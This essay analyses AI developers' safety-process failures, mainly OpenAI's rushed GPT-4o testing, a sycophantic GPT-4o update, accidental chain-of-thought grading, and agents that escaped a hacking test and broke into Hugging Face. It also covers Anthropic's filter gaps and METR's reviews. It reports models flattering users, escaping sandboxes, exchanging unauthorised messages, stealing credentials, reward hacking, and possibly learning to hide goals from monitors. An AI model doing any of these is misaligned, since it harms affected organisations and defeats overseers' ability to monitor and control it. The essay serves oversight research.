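In summer 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic dangers so that the company could keep its May launch date for GPT-4o. According to Futurism's summary of the story, OpenAI squeezed the tests into a single week and employees protested. One person familiar with the launch said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

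A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said rehearsals had left enough time to finish the tests. But this person agreed that testing had been squeezed, and said the team had decided afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

OpenAI already had the tests, but it lacked the technical means to finish them comfortably before the launch. It also had some formal structure, having published the trial version of its Preparedness Framework five months earlier. But if these accounts are right, it set the launch date before it had the results, and no rule led it to move the date when employees objected. Its habit was to expect the model to pass. The party is weak evidence of that, because companies have to book parties in advance, but the employees' complaint also supports it.

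The team's resolution was at most a change of attitude. The first published change that bears on the problem came in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which made greater use of automated tests. This saves time but doesn't guarantee the testers any set amount of it. Nobody in these accounts names a danger that the hurried tests missed, so we can't tell whether another week would have changed the decision.

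### The testers who thought a model was "off"

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. CNBC reported in May that some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt "off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

In the second of its two published explanations, from early May 2025, the company said that its usual tests had given good results and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable results against a few people's unease, and they released the update.

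A test for flattery would have helped, but the testers noticed that something was wrong even without one. The gap in formal structure was more serious. The testers could comment, but nobody had decided beforehand how much their impression should count against good figures. The company usually trusted what it could measure, which is often sensible. We don't know how many earlier models had felt slightly wrong to a tester and then caused no trouble. If testers had raised similar doubts about half of all harmless releases, ignoring them once more would have been a reasonable mistake.

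OpenAI first withdrew the update, then announced a new rule and new tests together. Under the rule, problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the figures look good. The tests would cover flattery. OpenAI's later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that testers' unease alone would now stop a launch, because that model had reportedly done badly on tests as well.

### A rule that nobody could check

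Many of OpenAI's monitors depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If training also grades that reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score, including plans to misbehave. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading it.

In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had broken this policy by accident while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had found out through a new automated system that searches training runs for the error. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company's account, reports no clear loss in how well monitors can read the models, though it can't exclude effects that are harder to measure. ("CoT" is chain of thought and "RL" is reinforcement learning.)

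The automated search was the missing tool. OpenAI had the formal rule, but evidently no step to check before each run that the people setting it up had followed the rule. Staff probably tended to assume that a rule everyone agreed with was being followed. The result resembles decoupling, except that nobody seems to have wanted to avoid the rule.

Anthropic made the same mistake. In the training of three of its models, including Mythos, the graders could see the reasoning in 8 per cent of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Researchers at both companies understood the reason for the rule, but both companies broke it without noticing. Stronger belief in the rule would not have helped much, because the people who set up these runs had no way to see the fault. Of the four incidents, this one best supports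 starting with tools.

OpenAI had shown an early draft to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the company and thought its evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. He also explained what the evidence could have missed. The faulty grader handled 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. If one in a thousand of those had mentioned a dangerous goal and lost marks for it, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements but perhaps enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. He put the chance that the training had hidden something of this kind at roughly 3 per cent.

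Unusually, the new tool came before anyone knew there was a problem. OpenAI then measured the damage, asked outsiders to comment, and said it was working on better internal processes. Redwood Research thinks the automated search may well prevent this particular error. It worries more about similar errors for which nobody has built a search, and says companies need organisational practices to prevent those. Its essay on Anthropic's case, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, makes much the same complaint.

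### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to trace what people at the company knew.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the internet and exchanging messages without permission | The sightings lead to no wider response |
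| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared internal service fails, responders find a serious intrusion | They take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service is working | The company resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
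| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Responders find stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public |

#### The monitors that were switched on elsewhere

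OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company had also removed the safeguards its customers' models have, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer.

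The test was also faulty. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had given tasks with no known solution to a very persistent model, with fewer safeguards than usual and no monitoring of its reasoning.

The monitors worked, and the failure lay in the decision about where to use them. OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which apparently did not include an internal test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was unimpressed and told Fortune that keeping a close watch on what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

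#### The warnings that went nowhere

Staff noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, but no formal rule required anyone to connect these observations. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the next response did not know that the messages existed or why they mattered.

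Those leaders treated the intrusion of 5 July as a security problem. Their staff closed the hole, removed the agents' access and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was competent work, but it didn't explain why the models had tried to get out. The hacking tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI had stopped its tests before the disaster but restarted them too soon, so the authority to approve a restart mattered at least as much as the authority to stop.

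The incident also didn't fall clearly under either security or alignment. Security staff know how to find an intruder, while alignment researchers are more likely to ask what an odd action reveals about a model. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual incident categories and may require several specialist teams.

It is hardest to tell whether habit failed, because OpenAI hasn't said why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have thought that a hacking test is supposed to set off security alarms. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, or worried about the consequences of a false alarm. The company would need better training in the first case, a clearer rule in the second, and a change in how managers treat people in the third. Robinson blames overconfidence for failures of this kind. The choice of what to monitor fits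 his view, but the staff who raised and investigated the warnings were paying attention.

Outsiders haven't examined this part of the story. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices, where staff gave them more than a thousand complete records of what the agents had thought and done. They took no payment, and they investigated the models' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say where it removed anything important to their conclusions. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did, but mainly the company's word on what managers knew.

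#### What OpenAI changed, and in what order

On 20 July responders blocked the hacking test and cut off most network access from the systems where it had run. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. To stop a model, a company evidently needs an accurate list of everywhere it is running.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and during the pause it strengthened the isolation of its research systems. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The company also extended its monitoring to training and tests in which models use tools, including the kind that had gone wrong in July.

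The monitoring came with a goal of sending alerts within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause after the most serious alerts. On 19 July, that decision took more than ten times as long, measured from the alert to the first attempts to stop the tests.

OpenAI began with emergency containment, then introduced stronger tools with a rule attached to them, and left the more general rules on escalation and authority until last. It was still developing some of those general rules when it announced them on 26 August. In the same period, it reportedly broke up its Preparedness team. Its plan for responding to incidents doesn't say how managers will treat someone who pauses a run unnecessarily.

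The order made sense in an emergency, because closing a network connection takes hours, while agreeing on authority takes weeks. But the September run that failed to stop automatically showed the drawback. By then OpenAI could detect trouble within minutes, but some staff still didn't know what was supposed to happen next.

OpenAI made these changes partly because of the incident and partly because of Astra's hacking abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it might have changed less if Astra had lacked those abilities.

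### The same gap at Anthropic

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that safeguards often exist but don't cover everything they should. In four tests, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet connection. An outside partner had built the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 old records.

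That search missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, so nobody at Anthropic had known about it for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

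A longer gap affected Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons, which did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic credits its safety policy with producing these filters, so both the rule and the tool existed, but neither reached the contractors.

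Fixing such gaps is partly a technical task and partly an organisational one. A developer needs a list of every place where its models run and the safeguards that apply there, and software can help keep the list current. But a particular person has to be responsible for the places that have no safeguards, including any decision to leave them that way.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

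In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models probably don't have strong abilities that they can hide, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser forms.

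In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will no longer hold as the models improve, and the reviewers gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

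They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and a method that would report "low" whether the risk was low or high provides little information. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

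The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. In November, after Anthropic had given it a lot of other private data, METR published a second review, which covered the section on automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

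Much of what METR criticised was technical, because nobody yet has tests that can rule out well-hidden misalignment. The timing of its review was a matter of formal structure. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's first review appeared more than three months after that date, too late to influence the decisions that the August report supported, though it could influence the next report. An outside reviewer who finds the argument inadequate also has no power to delay anything, so Anthropic's leaders decide whether to treat the criticism as a reason to slow down.

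In one respect, this is more useful evidence than another incident would be. METR judged the process when it had not obviously led to disaster, so hindsight had less influence on the verdict.

### How far to trust these cases

On a simple count of the four OpenAI incidents, the organisation failed more often than the tools. In three of them, somebody had objected or noticed a problem in time. Employees protested about the GPT-4o tests, testers disliked the flattering model, and staff saw the agents misbehaving weeks before the attack. The fourth, the grading error, went unnoticed until a new tool found it.

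But the count is biased because it leaves out problems that nobody detected. Those are failures of tools almost by definition, and Anthropic's January incident would have been one of them if staff had not been gathering records for METR. Journalists also prefer stories with an ignored warning, and a warning looks clearer once people know what followed it. On 27 June the on-call staff had one alert from a test designed to produce suspicious activity, and they did not have the table above.

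The sources also have their own interests. OpenAI wrote the main accounts of three of the incidents, while the GPT-4o account relies largely on anonymous staff. A company may find it less embarrassing to describe an unknown software flaw than a manager's bad decision. About one and a half of the 38 pages in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack cover changes to who escalates and who decides. OpenAI published the report five weeks after it first admitted its part. In the meantime, other AI executives demanded more detail and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026).

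Successes are even harder to find. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, and discarded three days of work to undo the damage. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it checked them, and found faults in more than 10 per cent. In both cases Anthropic gave up time before anything had gone badly wrong. The public knows about them because Anthropic mentioned them in August while explaining its later incidents, as ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports. OpenAI may have stopped many runs in good time without telling anyone. Without knowing how many dangerous runs it stopped in the year before July, we can't tell whether the attack was a rare lapse in a process that mostly worked or whether the process was rarely applied.

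### What near-miss records would settle

Developers could answer much of this by publishing records of near misses, including the ones they handled well. METR has asked for independent investigations that establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed, and whether the planned repairs address the cause, according to The Decoder. A full investigation might take weeks or months. A near-miss record could be much shorter, and for the purpose of separating tools from organisation it would need four times:

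1. when the behaviour began
2. when a person or a monitor first noticed it
3. when someone with the authority to stop it understood what was happening
4. when it stopped

A long delay before anyone notices a problem suggests that the tools failed. If people notice it but the news is slow to reach someone with authority, the rules for passing on information are probably at fault. If someone with the facts and the authority still waits, the likely reason is reluctance or a belief that the problem isn't serious, both of which belong to culture.

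OpenAI's dates for the Hugging Face attack give a rough measure of each delay in the response. Agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and a team noticed such activity about two weeks later. People who could stop the tests did not grasp that something was badly wrong until 19 or 20 July, nearly eight weeks after that. They began stopping the tests between five and six hours later. By far the longest delay was therefore in getting what some employees knew to the people who could act on it. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay by producing alerts that nobody could misread, but the first need was for someone to pass the information on.

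Researchers can learn little about the usual pattern from one incident. With a few hundred incident records from several companies, they could see which delay is normally longest. They could also compare developers that changed their tools first with those that first changed who may stop a run, and check which delays then became shorter. This would be weaker evidence than a trial with random starting dates, because companies differ in many other ways, but it would cover real events, including decisions too rare for a trial.

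The records would have to include unnecessary pauses, so that readers could tell an overcautious company from a safe one. Readers would also need to know how many runs each developer carried out, because 20 near misses in 100 runs is a much higher rate than 20 in 10,000. A rise in reports might be good news, as it probably was among British Airways pilots in the 1990s.

An AI developer can't record near misses it doesn't notice. It could estimate how many it overlooks by having outsiders thoroughly search a random sample of old runs every few months. If the outsiders found ten serious cases and the developer had already recorded nine of them, its monitors and staff would be catching most serious cases. If it had recorded only two, it should improve its detection before drawing conclusions about how well its people respond.
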